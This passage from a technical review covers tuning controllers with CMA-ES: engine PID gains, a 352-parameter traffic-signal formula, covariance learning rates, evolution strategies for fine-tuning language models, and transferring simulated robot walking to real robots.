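Restarts also bring back a setting that depends on the units of the cost. The updates use only ranks, but a rule such as "stop when recent best costs lie within 0.1 of each other" uses the costs themselves. Anyone who multiplies the cost by 1,000 must multiply this tolerance by 1,000 too.

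No default cost function or episode length suits every problem. If an episode for the tank lasts ten minutes, the search will favour gains that heat the water quickly, even if they make the temperature swing for the rest of the day. Much of the work of tuning is therefore defining the problem rather than choosing the controller's gains.

### Coupled controllers in engine models

*Using CMA-ES for Tuning Coupled PID Controllers within Models of Combustion Engines* (Henclová, 2019) shows how much these choices can matter. A PID controller is a PI controller with a third gain, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Henclová's test model had one cylinder and three controllers, which acted on the air intake, the fuel-air ratio and the compression ratio. Each controller disturbed the quantities the others were meant to hold steady, so an engineer could not tune them one at a time. Simulations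 of real engines took up to several minutes each, so an overnight search could run only a few thousand.

The cost added up the errors eᵢ of all three quantities:

F = Σ (1/|targetᵢ|) ∫ (t + 1)|eᵢ(t)| dt.

Dividing by the target makes a temperature comparable with a pressure, and the factor t + 1 penalises later errors more. Henclová also left out the first part of the simulation, when large errors are unavoidable. This was safe because experience with these engines showed that it didn't lead to unacceptable controllers. Henclová cautions that leaving out early errors would not suit systems in which a large overshoot does harm.

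The calibration tuned six gains, two per controller, and ran each version of CMA-ES ten times. The table gives the number of simulations needed to reach a cost of 0.5, with a limit of 12,000. The best version used BIPOP restarts, the default population, negative weights for bad candidates and elitist selection, in which the previous parents compete with the new candidates. Every other row differs from the best version only in the settings listed.

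| Change from the best version | Fewest | Most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 268 | 2,267 | 1,098 |
| No negative weights | 327 | 5,361 | 2,184 |
| No elitist selection | 644 | 10,877 | 4,145 |
| Neither of these | 812 | over 12,000 | over 5,334 |
| Different step-size rule | 926 | over 12,000 | over 4,724 |
| Twice the population and parents | 1,533 | 8,812 | 3,273 |
| Twice the population, same number of parents | 697 | 10,973 | 4,181 |
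| Restart tolerance 20% lower | 987 | 8,980 | 3,147 |
| Restart tolerance 20% higher | 674 | 4,990 | 2,058 |
| Restart tolerance doubled | 871 | 4,960 | 2,837 |
| Cost includes all early errors | 919 | 9,567 | 3,687 |
| Cost omits the first 0.6 s instead of 1.2 s | 354 | 11,169 | 2,963 |

The standard algorithm has negative weights but no elitist selection, so it matches the row with an average of 4,145, nearly four times the best. Changing the cost function made almost as much difference as changing the selection rule. Part of the cost function's effect may be an artefact, because including the early errors can only raise the cost, which would make a fixed target of 0.5 harder to reach.

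Ten runs are also few for results this variable. If the standard deviation of the run lengths is about as large as their average, which the ranges make plausible, each average has a standard error of roughly a third of its value. Chance could then explain many of the twofold differences, and picking the best of twelve versions tends to overstate how well that version performs.

The effect of scaling is clearer. Henclová's program multiplies every search coordinate by a rough guess of the corresponding gain. The search took 76 simulations on average when the engineer's own gains were used as the guess. Guesses 10, 100 and 1,000 times too small raised this to 317, 592 and 812, and guesses 10 and 100 times too large raised it to 1,049 and 2,061. None of the methods tested worked when the guess was 1,000 times too large. CMA-ES can correct bad scaling as it runs, but here that took up to 27 times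 as many simulations.

Henclová compared CMA-ES with two other population methods, using 13 guesses and a limit of 10,000 simulations. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) moves a group of points, each drawn towards its own best position and the group's best. SHADE builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. CMA-ES reached the target in all 130 of its runs, while PSO failed in 36 of 65 and SHADE in 25 of 65. PSO could be faster when the guess was good. With guesses ten times too small for the six gains, it averaged 50 simulations, against 317 for CMA-ES. The comparison somewhat favoured CMA-ES, because Henclová had calibrated it on the same model but ran PSO on its package defaults.

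The method also worked on models of six real engines, of which two had one controller, three had two and one had three. Starting from the engineer's gains, it needed between 9 and 152 simulations on average. Starting guesses that were wrong by a factor of ten raised the averages to between 11 and 2,476. On one engine with two controllers, some runs were slow until Henclová adjusted the restart tolerance. On the engine with three, the search easily matched the engineer's solution but had difficulty finding gains that brought all three quantities to their targets. Henclová recommends that users watch plots of the engine's response and stop the search by hand, because a good objective value differs greatly from one model to another.

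### How much can better settings gain?

In the Leiden thesis *Algorithm design for mixed-integer black-box optimization problems with uncertainty*, Thomaser (2024) tuned CMA-ES itself on problems from an antilock braking system with two adjustable parameters and five vehicle set-ups. Thomaser first built a dataset of simulated braking distances, which cut an evaluation from minutes to milliseconds and made large comparisons possible.

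The score measured how quickly a run came within 20, 10, 5 and 1 centimetres of the best braking distance, with 1 as the ideal. Default CMA-ES with IPOP restarts scored between 0.76 and 0.98 on four of the five problems and 0.49 on the fifth. Thomaser then tried 864 configurations, with 200 runs of up to 2,000 evaluations on each problem. The best configuration for each problem improved the score by 0.5%, 1.1%, 3.7% and 4.3% on the first four and by 21% on the fifth. The best single configuration for all five improved the score by 2.9% on average. Tuning the learning rates as well raised this to 3.6%.

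Such a search makes no sense for an engineer who needs to solve one slow-to-evaluate problem once. Thomaser therefore looked for substitutes that are quick to evaluate, generating a million artificial functions from random formulas, measuring features of their landscapes and selecting those most similar to the braking problems. Settings tuned on these functions improved the braking scores by 1.1% on average, and settings tuned on similar standard test functions by 1.9%. On a ten-parameter test problem, tuning on substitutes gained 1.7%, compared with 2.1% from tuning on the problem directly.

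In an earlier attempt at transfer, Thomaser chose settings separately for each problem. On the hardest braking problem, the configuration from the most similar artificial functions scored 35% worse than the default. The cause was elitist selection, which suited the smooth artificial functions but not the noisy braking data. Ruling it out and fixing the treatment of bounds turned the loss into a gain of 21%. Elitist selection had helped Henclová, whose engine simulations were deterministic. With noise, an elitist search can hold on to a candidate that got a lucky score, so the default is safer for most controllers.

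Thomaser's results only partly support the default learning rates. The best values of c_σ and c_c were scattered across almost the whole permitted range, with no clear trend away from the defaults. But all five tuning runs on the braking problems led to a slightly higher c_μ and a lower c₁, so that the latest batch has more influence on the covariance matrix and the evolution path has less. An initial step-size two or three times the default also tended to help on all five problems.

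Tuning can bring much larger gains on harder benchmarks. De Nobel and colleagues tuned their modular CMA-ES separately for each of 24 five-parameter test functions, using 50,000 trial runs per function. This at least halved the evaluations needed on most functions and often cut them by orders of magnitude. Default CMA-ES frequently failed on functions with many local minima. However, these runs had to come within 10⁻⁸ of the optimum, and few controllers need that precision. Thomaser, for example, counts a braking problem as solved when the braking distance is within one centimetre of the best.

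### Comparison with learning methods and Bayesian optimisation

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks as policies, involves many more choices. *MuFlex* (2025) tuned soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method, to control a group of buildings. It first ran a random search over basic settings such as learning rates, then tested the networks' depth, width and layer types. Finally, it ran a grid search over four ways of initialising the weights, six activation functions and three forms of random action. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) tuned SAC and another popular method, PPO, separately for a cart-pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor.

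Settings for one task often transfer poorly to another. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), SAC and several variants lost roughly 20–30% of their best performance when they used one configuration for a whole set of tasks with discrete actions. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained policies from recorded data and scored them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the policy that produced the data. Across 25 environments, library defaults scored 0.47, defaults derived from other environments scored 0.70 and full tuning scored 0.93. The choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of cases, and the most influential setting often changed from one task to the next. Omi and colleagues suggest running 25 to 50 tuning trials, each of which requires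 training a policy.

Some settings do matter little. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) varied one central setting of PPO and one of another method, MPO, over several orders of magnitude on a cart-pole task, and no value clearly beat the defaults. None of these experiments compares sensitivity with CMA-ES on the same problems, and their percentages measure different things from Thomaser's. CMA-ES clearly has fewer settings to choose, but these figures don't show how its sensitivity to them compares with that of the other methods.

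Bayesian optimisation comes closer to CMA-ES in how few settings the user has to choose. Its settings include the assumed smoothness of the cost, the assumed noise level and the rule for selecting the next point, but software usually supplies defaults or estimates these from the data. Thomaser compared two related model-based methods, SMAC and TPE, with a version of CMA-ES on the task of tuning up to fifteen settings of CMA-ES itself. All three ran on default settings, so the CMA-ES tuner was no easier to set up. They found configurations of similar quality, but the CMA-ES tuner finished in a third to a half of the time, partly because it could test a whole generation in parallel.

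All these methods need a cost or reward and an episode length. Deep reinforcement learning also requires choices about networks and training, which CMA-ES avoids. In that sense CMA-ES has few hyperparameters, and users can usually leave its learning rates at their defaults, even where slightly different values would do better. The scaling of the gains, the population size and the restart tolerance still need attention, and on a slow simulator a poor choice can keep the search from finishing overnight.

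## Why does it work best with a few continuous parameters?

For n parameters, the covariance matrix C has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, and each evaluation provides only one candidate's rank to learn them from. The default learning rates therefore fall roughly as 1/n², because if they are too high, a few lucky candidates can distort the whole matrix. Hansen considers rates proportional to 1/n² rather conservative for large n, but finds that rates proportional to 1/n^1.5 are already slightly too high to be stable.

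### How long the matrix takes to learn

Suppose for simplicity that only the better half of each batch has weights. Each generation then keeps a share 1 − c₁ − c_μ of the old matrix, and after 1/(c₁ + c_μ) generations the starting matrix contributes only about 37% of C. Multiplying by the population size λ converts this into a time constant in evaluations:

T = λ/(c₁ + c_μ).

Putting Hansen's default formulas into this expression gives the following values.

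| Parameters n | Free entries in C | λ | Time constant T (evaluations) | T per free entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 62 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 257 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 210 | 12 | 883 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 17 | 19,400 | 3.8 |
| 352 | 62,128 | 21 | 235,000 | 3.8 |

After one time constant (T evaluations), more than a third of the matrix still comes from the initial round sampling distribution, so adapting to a long, narrow valley usually takes several time constants. If noise means that each evaluation must average ten episodes, a controller with ten gains needs about 2,600 episodes per time constant. The default negative weights subtract old variance instead of letting it fade, but they don't change c₁ or c_μ.

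The mean and the step-size adapt much faster than the covariance matrix. With 100 parameters, a competitive strategy on a round, bowl-shaped objective can halve its distance to the optimum in about 280 evaluations, while replacing most of the matrix takes 19,400.

One exception is a cigar-shaped function, which has a single long axis. Hansen notes that the number of evaluations needed to reach a nearly optimal matrix then grows only in proportion to n. Successive moves along the axis lengthen the evolution path, which acts like a higher learning rate in that direction. A controller whose gains trade off along one line may therefore need far fewer evaluations than the table suggests, but this saving does not extend to a controller with dozens of separate trade-offs.

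### The traffic-signal policy

The traffic-light formula of Ault and colleagues has 352 weights and exponents. Each update took 24 simulated episodes, and performance became stable after about 4,600 episodes, or roughly 190 updates. With a full covariance matrix and default learning rates, 190 updates replace about 2% of C if each episode in an update tested a different candidate. Ault and colleagues give a population size of 12, which would fit two episodes per candidate and reduce the share to about 1%.

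The step-size had time to adapt, because at this size its evolution path has a memory of roughly 40 to 60 generations. On an ideal round bowl, the same number of episodes would shrink the distance to the optimum by a factor of 5 if each candidate ran twice, or 26 if each ran once. The improvement therefore came mainly from moving the mean and adjusting σ, unless one direction dominated the problem. Repeating the search with C fixed to the identity matrix would test this, and the framework of de Nobel and colleagues includes that option.

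### How many parameters controllers have

Most designed controllers are much smaller. A PID controller has three gains, and Henclová's three coupled controllers had six in total. Model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short forecast of the system's behaviour, often uses one weight for each state variable and one for each input. A drone with 12 state variables and 4 inputs would therefore have 16 weights. If a four-legged robot has eight joints that follow sine waves with a shared frequency, but each joint has its own amplitude, offset and phase, its gait has 25 parameters.

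The default time constant for adapting C is about 590 evaluations for 16 parameters and 1,350 for 25. Henclová's limit was an overnight search of a few thousand simulations, which covers at least a couple of these time constants, so C has a chance to adapt usefully.

### Why the parameters should be continuous

CMA-ES learns from the ranking of nearby points, so a small change in a parameter should usually change the cost. The cost may still have jumps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) explains that averaging such a cost over normally distributed samples gives a smooth function of the distribution's mean. The search can therefore cross a jump as long as its samples fall on both sides of it.

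A plateau wider than the cloud of candidates is worse, because all the candidates tie, so their order is arbitrary and the mean wanders. For example, if a thermometer reports only whole degrees, a heater that switches on below 49.2 °C behaves exactly like one that switches on below 49.4 °C. If the best candidate ties with the one 70% of the way down the ranking, Hansen's sample program enlarges the step-size, by roughly half for small problems. But Hansen says a flat cost should normally be a reason to stop and rethink the cost function.

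Integer settings also create plateaus. Suppose a program rounds one coordinate to choose how many heaters to run, the mean is at 3.2, and the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1. A candidate must reach 3.5 to run a fourth heater, which happens about once in 740 samples, so with six candidates per generation, a fourth heater gets tried about once in 120 generations. Unordered choices, such as which of three sensors to use, fit even less well because the distance between two options has no meaning.

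A coarse score can produce ties even when every parameter is continuous. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) studied evolution strategies simpler than CMA-ES that train language models on answers scored right or wrong. When two candidates get the same number of answers right, the search cannot rank them. They derived the probability of such ties from the model's accuracy, the number of questions and the correlation between the two candidates' answers. Their formula was off by 0.02 on average over 12 configurations. This is a reason to score a controller on a graded measure, such as seconds of delay, rather than a count of passed tests.

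### Comparisons on neural-network policies

Neural networks have continuous weights, but usually many of them. *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) used CMA-ES to train networks that balance one or two poles on a moving cart. In some tasks the network received the velocities, and in others it had to infer them from past positions. A run succeeded when a network kept the poles up for 100,000 time steps.

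The table gives the average number of balancing attempts over 50 runs. CoSyNE is another evolutionary method, and the column after it shows the best result from Q-learning, policy gradients and related methods. The last column estimates how much of the initial matrix CMA-ES had replaced by then, based on the paper's learning rate and default population size.

| Task | Weights | CMA-ES | CoSyNE | Best non-evolutionary | Share of C replaced |
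|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pole, velocities given | 14 | 91 | 98 | 540 | 7% |
| Two poles, velocities given | 20 | 585 | 954 | 4,981* | 19% |
| One pole, no velocities | 8 | 192 | 127 | 1,893* | 35% |
| Two poles, no velocities | 10 | 860 | 1,249 | 5,649* | 73% |
| Same, with a penalty for swinging | 10 | 1,141 | 3,416 | none reported | 83% |

*This method had to balance the poles for only 10,000 steps.

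CMA-ES won four of the five comparisons, with networks of only 8 to 20 weights. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel argue that detecting correlations between weights is crucial, but on the first two tasks the search usually finished before it could have adapted much to those correlations. On the two hardest tasks it ran long enough to replace most of the initial covariance matrix, so the argument is more plausible there.

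The comparison also favours CMA-ES somewhat, since it reports CMA-ES's best result from many network designs and step-sizes for each task but takes the rivals' results from earlier studies. The single-pole task with velocities was so easy that guessing weights at random solved it in only 199 attempts. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel called for more ambitious benchmarks, and cited later work in which meaningless extra inputs seriously impaired their method.

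*Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Methods in Continuous Control* (Zhang and Zaiane, 2017) used larger networks, with two hidden layers of either 16 or 64 units. It compared CMA-ES and two other evolutionary methods with three deep reinforcement-learning methods, running each ten times on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, and walking on two legs with and without obstacles. No method was consistently best. All the evolutionary methods solved the landing task, while most of the reinforcement-learning methods converged to a poor local optimum. Most of the reinforcement-learning methods did better on the walking tasks, and they also learned faster on the pendulum and the easier walking task.

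Larger networks usually helped the learning methods but sometimes harmed the evolutionary ones. The small walking network has 740 weights, which gives CMA-ES a default time constant of about a million evaluations. Each run ended after ten million simulation steps, so even with episodes of only 100 steps, the search would have made just 100,000 evaluations, a tenth of that time constant. Both studies are out of date on the rival methods, since deep reinforcement learning has changed a great deal since 2017.

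### Diagonal and low-rank matrices

One remedy for high dimension is a diagonal version of CMA-ES, which adapts one variance per parameter and ignores correlations. It has n numbers to learn instead of n(n + 1)/2, so its learning rate can fall as 1/n instead of 1/n². The cloud of samples can stretch along the axes but can't tilt. In the water-tank valley, where both scaled gains should rise together, the diagonal version would gain nothing, because the valley's curvature is the same along each axis. It also loses the invariance to rotation, so its success depends on how the engineer defines the parameters.

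*Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025) ran diagonal CMA-ES on a constrained problem with 5,000 variables. It lowered the objective by 1.2% in the first 5,000 evaluations and made no further progress in the rest of the 500,000-evaluation run. The paper attributes this to diagonal CMA-ES ignoring correlations between variables, but it used CMA-ES as a baseline for a competing method, and the constraint handling may also have contributed.

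Noise is a reason to accept the restriction. *Diagonal Hessian Approximation Based on Conjugacy Condition for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization Problems* (2026) uses uncertain curvature information only to rescale individual coordinates, on the view that a cautious diagonal update is better than using that information in a dense matrix.

A low-rank version keeps a round cloud of samples and adds a limited number k of learned directions, which requires storing about kn numbers for n parameters. It works well when only a few directions need their own scaling and fails when more than k do.

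Other variants aim mainly to save computing time. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy without a matrix* presents a method that avoids decomposing C, a step whose computing time grows with the cube of n, and proves that the method's candidates have the same distribution as those of standard CMA-ES. With step-size adaptation, the method also converged faster than the standard version in the paper's tests. The time saved per evaluation matters little for most controllers. Hansen's timing formula for a Pentium 4 gives about 4 milliseconds per evaluation at 352 parameters, far less than simulating a day of traffic is likely to take.

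### Language models with billions of parameters

Evolution strategies have also worked with billions of parameters, which seems to contradict all this. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per update. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 31.2% to 66.8% correct, while the best reinforcement-learning result was 55.1%. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning result. The evolution strategy scored highest on all seven models with the same settings, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model.

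Their algorithm is much simpler than CMA-ES. It adds independent normal noise ε_i of a fixed size σ to every weight, measures the reward of each of N candidates, and updates

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i,

where Z_i is the reward after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, and α is a fixed learning rate. Only the mean moves. The cloud stays round and there is no covariance matrix.

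Learning a full covariance matrix C for 7 billion parameters would be impossible. C would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ free entries, which would fill roughly 100 million terabytes at four bytes each. The default time constant for learning it would be around 10²⁰ evaluations. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) used 500 updates of 30 candidates, or 15,000 evaluations, in its follow-up experiments.

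When Dailey and colleagues trained models on small Sudoku puzzles and Countdown, for most of a run all 30 candidates scored worse than the model they were perturbed from, yet that model kept improving. In so many dimensions, random perturbations of a given σ have almost the same length, so the curvature of the reward lowers every candidate's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences still indicate which directions are better. Averaging over the N candidates preserves the useful part of the step and shrinks the rest by a factor of √N.

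With 30 candidates and 7 billion parameters, the useless part is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful one. To explain why this does so little harm, Dailey and colleagues approximate the expected gain from one update as

α‖g‖²/s − (α²/2N) tr(Q).

Here g is the gradient of the reward, s is the spread of the candidates' rewards divided by σ, and tr(Q) is the sum of the downward curvature over all directions. The number of parameters is not a separate term in the formula. Adding a billion directions in which the reward is flat would leave tr(Q) unchanged, so the search can drift along them without lowering the reward. In the experiments, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 candidates, where the curvature penalty had become small.

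*Neural Thickets* (2026) cites further evidence that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement from fine-tuning, and one study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters. Pretraining has also put the model in a region where small random changes do little damage. Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch, without this advantage, needed large populations, and they tested up to 1,048,576 candidates. Their method builds each perturbation from low-rank matrices to speed up the computation, but it doesn't learn a low-rank C.

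*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that direct search over billions of weights is effective. It proves that nearly all perturbations in a practical population are almost perpendicular to the direction that reduces the loss, and concludes that the search space must be small and contain directions relevant to the task. Dailey and colleagues agree about the geometry, which their ratio of 15,000 to 1 also describes. Whether direct search works depends on how much harm the perpendicular movement does, and their experiments suggest that it does little in large pretrained models.

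Smaller models may be more sensitive to the number of candidates. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the performance of a 0.5-billion-parameter model declined late in training with 8 or 16 candidates but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the choice between 16, 32 and 64 mattered much less.

In a designed controller, by contrast, the designer has usually kept only parameters that affect its behaviour, so a search has few directions in which it can drift without changing that behaviour. When ten gains differ widely in sensitivity or have to change together, a learned covariance matrix can help a great deal, and a simulator can often run the 257 evaluations per time constant.

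Researchers can also shrink the language-model problem until CMA-ES can handle it. *ESSA* (2025) freezes almost all of a 7-billion-parameter model and uses CMA-ES with a full covariance matrix to adjust about 1,800 numbers that scale directions found by earlier training. Sarkar and colleagues report that this matched a common reinforcement-learning method on mathematics benchmarks in much less time. But even with 1,800 parameters, the default time constant is about six million evaluations, so most of the benefit probably came from the choice of those parameters and not from a learned C.

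## What can an offline run show about a designed policy?

Agencies that run traffic lights are responsible for drivers' safety, so they are reluctant to install a controller whose decisions nobody can explain. Ault and colleagues therefore wrote a readable formula for choosing the lights instead of using a neural network. To judge whether the formula performed much worse than a network, they first needed good values for its 352 parameters, which they found using CMA-ES in a simulator.

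### A traffic signal with 352 parameters

The controller gives a green light to two traffic movements at a time, such as the northbound and southbound through lanes. For each permitted pair Φ it calculates a precedence, and the pair with the highest value gets the green light:

g(Φ) = [Σ (w_i s_i)^(p_i)] · [Σ (w′_j f_j)^(p′_j)].

The first sum covers six measurements s_i for each of the two movements: the number of stopped cars, the number of approaching cars, the total waiting time, the average waiting time, the queue length per lane and the average speed of approaching cars. The second sum covers four flags f_j. The length of the clearance interval needed to change the lights determines which flag equals 1, so the formula can account for the time lost in switching. Each measurement and flag has its own weight w and exponent p, which gives 24 parameters for the measurements and 8 for the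 flags, or 32 for each pair of movements. The intersection has 11 permitted pairs.

Ault and colleagues call a formula interpretable if increasing a given measurement always moves the precedence in the same direction. An engineer can then identify which measurement caused the lights to change, and can raise a single weight if, say, a short turning lane keeps overflowing.

The intersection of State Street and 4500 South in Murray, Utah, typically handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day. The state's transport department publishes vehicle counts for each five-minute interval. Ault and colleagues replayed three days from 2019, with 45,112, 51,298 and 61,261 vehicles, in the traffic simulator SUMO. Each episode covered one of these days from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m.

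Such an intersection usually uses actuated control. In SUMO's version, the movements get green lights in a fixed order, and each green lasts up to 300 seconds, depending on the traffic. The strongest alternative was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each choice of lights and picks the one with the highest estimate. Ault and colleagues also tuned their formula with PPO, which limits the size of each policy change, and with three methods of their own that train a DQN alongside the formula. The best of these, DRHQ, adjusts the formula to pick the lights with the network's highest estimate, but doesn't require it to reproduce the estimates.

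After tuning with CMA-ES, the formula was competitive with the DQN on all three days and reduced delay by up to 30% compared with actuated control. DRHQ's best reduction was 19.4%. The offline run therefore also suggested how much further the online methods could have reduced delay.

But those methods were far quicker. The table shows how many episodes each one needed to match or beat actuated control when tuning the formula. DRSQ is a close relative of DRHQ.

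| Method | Low and medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| DRHQ and DRSQ | 1 | 20 |
| PPO | about 15 | did not match it |
| CMA-ES | at least 600 (medium demand) | similar trend |

At the real intersection, CMA-ES would have needed 24 days of traffic for one update. With medium demand, it did worse than actuated control for at least 25 updates, or 600 days, and needed nearly 4,000 more days, about 11 years, to become stable. Some of the settings it tested failed to clear all the cars by the end of the simulated day.

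The mismatch between 12 candidates and 24 episodes per update is unexplained, but a more serious complication is that CMA-ES had a better target than the online methods. CMA-ES minimised each car's true delay, which SUMO reports when the car leaves the simulation, while the online methods had to learn from waiting times that sensors at a real intersection could observe. A DQN trained on true delay might have done better, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the formula is as good as the best possible network. It does show that the formula can compete with a network that learns from the information available at a real intersection.

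### What success and failure prove

Write J* for the lowest cost that any parameters of the formula can reach in the simulator. A search that ends at θ̂ establishes that

J* ≤ J(θ̂),

however it got there. It did not matter to Ault and colleagues that their search was slow and erratic, or that C had barely begun to adapt, because a better search could only have strengthened the result. One good parameter vector is enough to prove that good parameter vectors exist.

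After a poor result, the engineer can't tell whether the formula has no good parameters or the search missed them. In the traffic study, Ault and colleagues applied Q-learning directly to their formula and could not get a reasonable policy even with artificially light traffic, because the formula can't represent the intermediate values that Q-learning has to learn. PPO failed to match actuated control on the busiest day. CMA-ES found good parameters for the same formula, but an engineer who had tried only Q-learning and PPO might well have rejected it.

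The same doubt applies to the formulas that Ault and colleagues rejected. They tried one policy built from polynomials and another from waves of different frequencies (a Fourier basis), but after more than 100 rounds of tuning neither could clear the cars by the end of the day. If each round was an update of 24 episodes, the trial was fair but not conclusive, since the successful formula took about 190 updates to settle. The polynomial policy had also improved somewhat. Its terms may have differed in size by orders of magnitude. If so, a single initial step-size would have suited its weights badly. Henclová's engine searches failed when the initial guess was 1,000 times too large, even though good gains existed.

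Restarts make a failure more informative. Let q be the probability that one run finds good parameters if they exist. Then k independent runs all miss them with probability (1 − q)^k. Suppose an engineer thinks a new formula has a 50% chance of having good parameters. After five failed runs, that chance falls to 3% if q = 0.5, but only to 37% if q = 0.1. With q = 0.1, it is still 11% after twenty failed runs.

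Nobody knows q for a new formula, but larger populations usually raise it when the cost has many local minima, and IPOP automatically increases the population at each restart. CMA-ES's low sensitivity to its settings also helps, because a failed run is less likely to be due to a badly chosen learning rate. With a more sensitive method, the engineer would have to repeat the search over many settings before blaming the formula. Restarts help less when all the runs share a flaw, such as a badly scaled parameter, because the runs then tend to fail together.

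An engineer can also test the search on a problem with a known answer. Dao and Fern (2026) did this in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, where they used CMA-ES to make one simulation of a four-legged robot behave like another. They chose six friction and inertia values for the target simulation by hand, and the search recovered five of them to within 5% and the sixth to within 16%.

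CMA-ES did much worse when Dao and Fern replaced the six numbers with small neural networks that corrected the movement of each joint. Retraining the robot's walking policy in the resulting simulator brought no benefit. They attribute the poor results to the larger search space, which made the optimisation more likely to get trapped in local minima. In another test, they added a virtual spring to one joint of the target, an effect that no friction or inertia value can reproduce. CMA-ES then kept widening its search without finding any useful relation between the parameters and the cost. A step-size that keeps growing like this is a warning that the parameters may be unable to reproduce the target's behaviour. The networks did work on the spring problem, where they had to correct only one joint. A network of that design has about 100 weights, so this was a much smaller search than correcting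 every joint of the robot.

All these checks multiply the number of episodes, but running simulations in parallel keeps the time manageable. If simulating a day of traffic takes five minutes, the 4,600 episodes of the traffic study would take 16 days on one processor but 16 hours on 24, because every episode in an update can run at once. Ten restarts could run in parallel on 240 processors and also finish in 16 hours.

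### Lucky scores and simulator errors

A search that collects thousands of noisy scores will find some that overstate how well the controller performs. Suppose a thousand pairs of gains for the water tank all have an expected cost of 2.0, and the costs of single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each pair is evaluated on one episode, the lowest of the thousand scores will be about 0.4 on average. With ten episodes per evaluation it will be about 1.5, which still looks like a 25% improvement even though all the pairs perform equally well.

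The remedy is to rerun the chosen controller on random draws not used in the search, and to report only that result. Ault and colleagues ran 30 trials with different random seeds, which changes when cars arrive within each five-minute interval. But they tuned and tested the formula on the same three days of traffic counts. Only a test on other days would show whether weights tuned for one Wednesday in May do worse on the next Wednesday.

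New random draws don't help with errors in the simulator itself. The real cost of a parameter vector is

J_real(θ) = J_sim(θ) + b(θ),

where b(θ) is the simulator's error for those parameters. A search that minimises J_sim favours parameters for which the simulator is too optimistic, just as it favours lucky scores. Unlike luck, though, b(θ) is the same in every repetition, so averaging can't remove it.

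A controller tuned only in simulation can perform much worse on the real robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes a four-legged robot whose controller came from an evolutionary search run entirely in simulation. The simulated robot moved 1.29 metres in ten seconds, but the real one moved only 0.41. Another search also tested a few candidates on the robot and favoured controllers that behaved similarly in both settings. After 200,000 simulated evaluations and 11 tests on the robot, it produced a controller that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality, more than double the first controller's real distance.

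The traffic study has no comparable measurement. In its SUMO simulation, cars are equally likely to appear at any moment within a five-minute interval, whereas a signal further up the road would release them in groups. The study also assumes that sensors can supply all six measurements in real time. The formula has not been tried at the intersection, so the 30% reduction in delay has been shown only in simulation.

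### From simulated walking to real robots

Humanoid walking is a harder test of transfer because a poorly controlled robot falls over. In *Humanoid Robots Learning to Walk Faster* (2013), Farchy, Barrett and colleagues tuned 17 parameters of a walking controller for the Nao, a robot a little over half a metre tall. They ran CMA-ES in a simulator with 150 candidates per generation because their cluster could run 150 jobs at once.

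CMA-ES readily found walks that worked only in the simulator. The simulated joints had no friction and very loose torque limits, so the search found parameters that moved them much faster than the real robot's joints could move. The objective function penalized falling, but the real robot still fell more often than the simulated one. No walk from the unmodified simulator was consistently stable on the robot.

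Farchy and colleagues then recorded about ten minutes of the real robot's movements and trained a model to predict where its joints would end up after each command. In the simulator, they replaced each command with a blend of 70% of the original and 30% of the model's prediction, because the prediction alone was so jittery that the simulated robot often fell. With this correction, CMA-ES found some walks that worked on the robot, but few that were faster.

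An expert therefore narrowed the search by fixing seven parameters at their original values. These parameters depended on the balance sensors, which the simulator represented poorly. The expert also gave the search a wider initial spread in the leg-swing parameter, which seemed to increase speed. After four rounds of tuning and testing, the robot walked at 17.1 cm/s, up from 13.5. The experiment can't separate the expert's contribution to this 27% gain from that of CMA-ES and the corrected simulator.

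The correction also went out of date. By the third round, the walk had changed so much that the model no longer predicted the joints accurately, so Farchy and colleagues had to record new data. The speed then rose from 14.6 to 15.9 cm/s in tests with shortened steps, although the robot sometimes fell. With a further correction, the robot walked slightly slower but did not fall in any of its trials.

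Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, used a more elaborate correction on the same type of robot. They trained one neural network on 15 real walks to predict how the robot's joints respond to a command, and another to predict which command produces a given response in the simulator. Together, the networks replace each command with one that makes the simulated joints respond as the real ones would.

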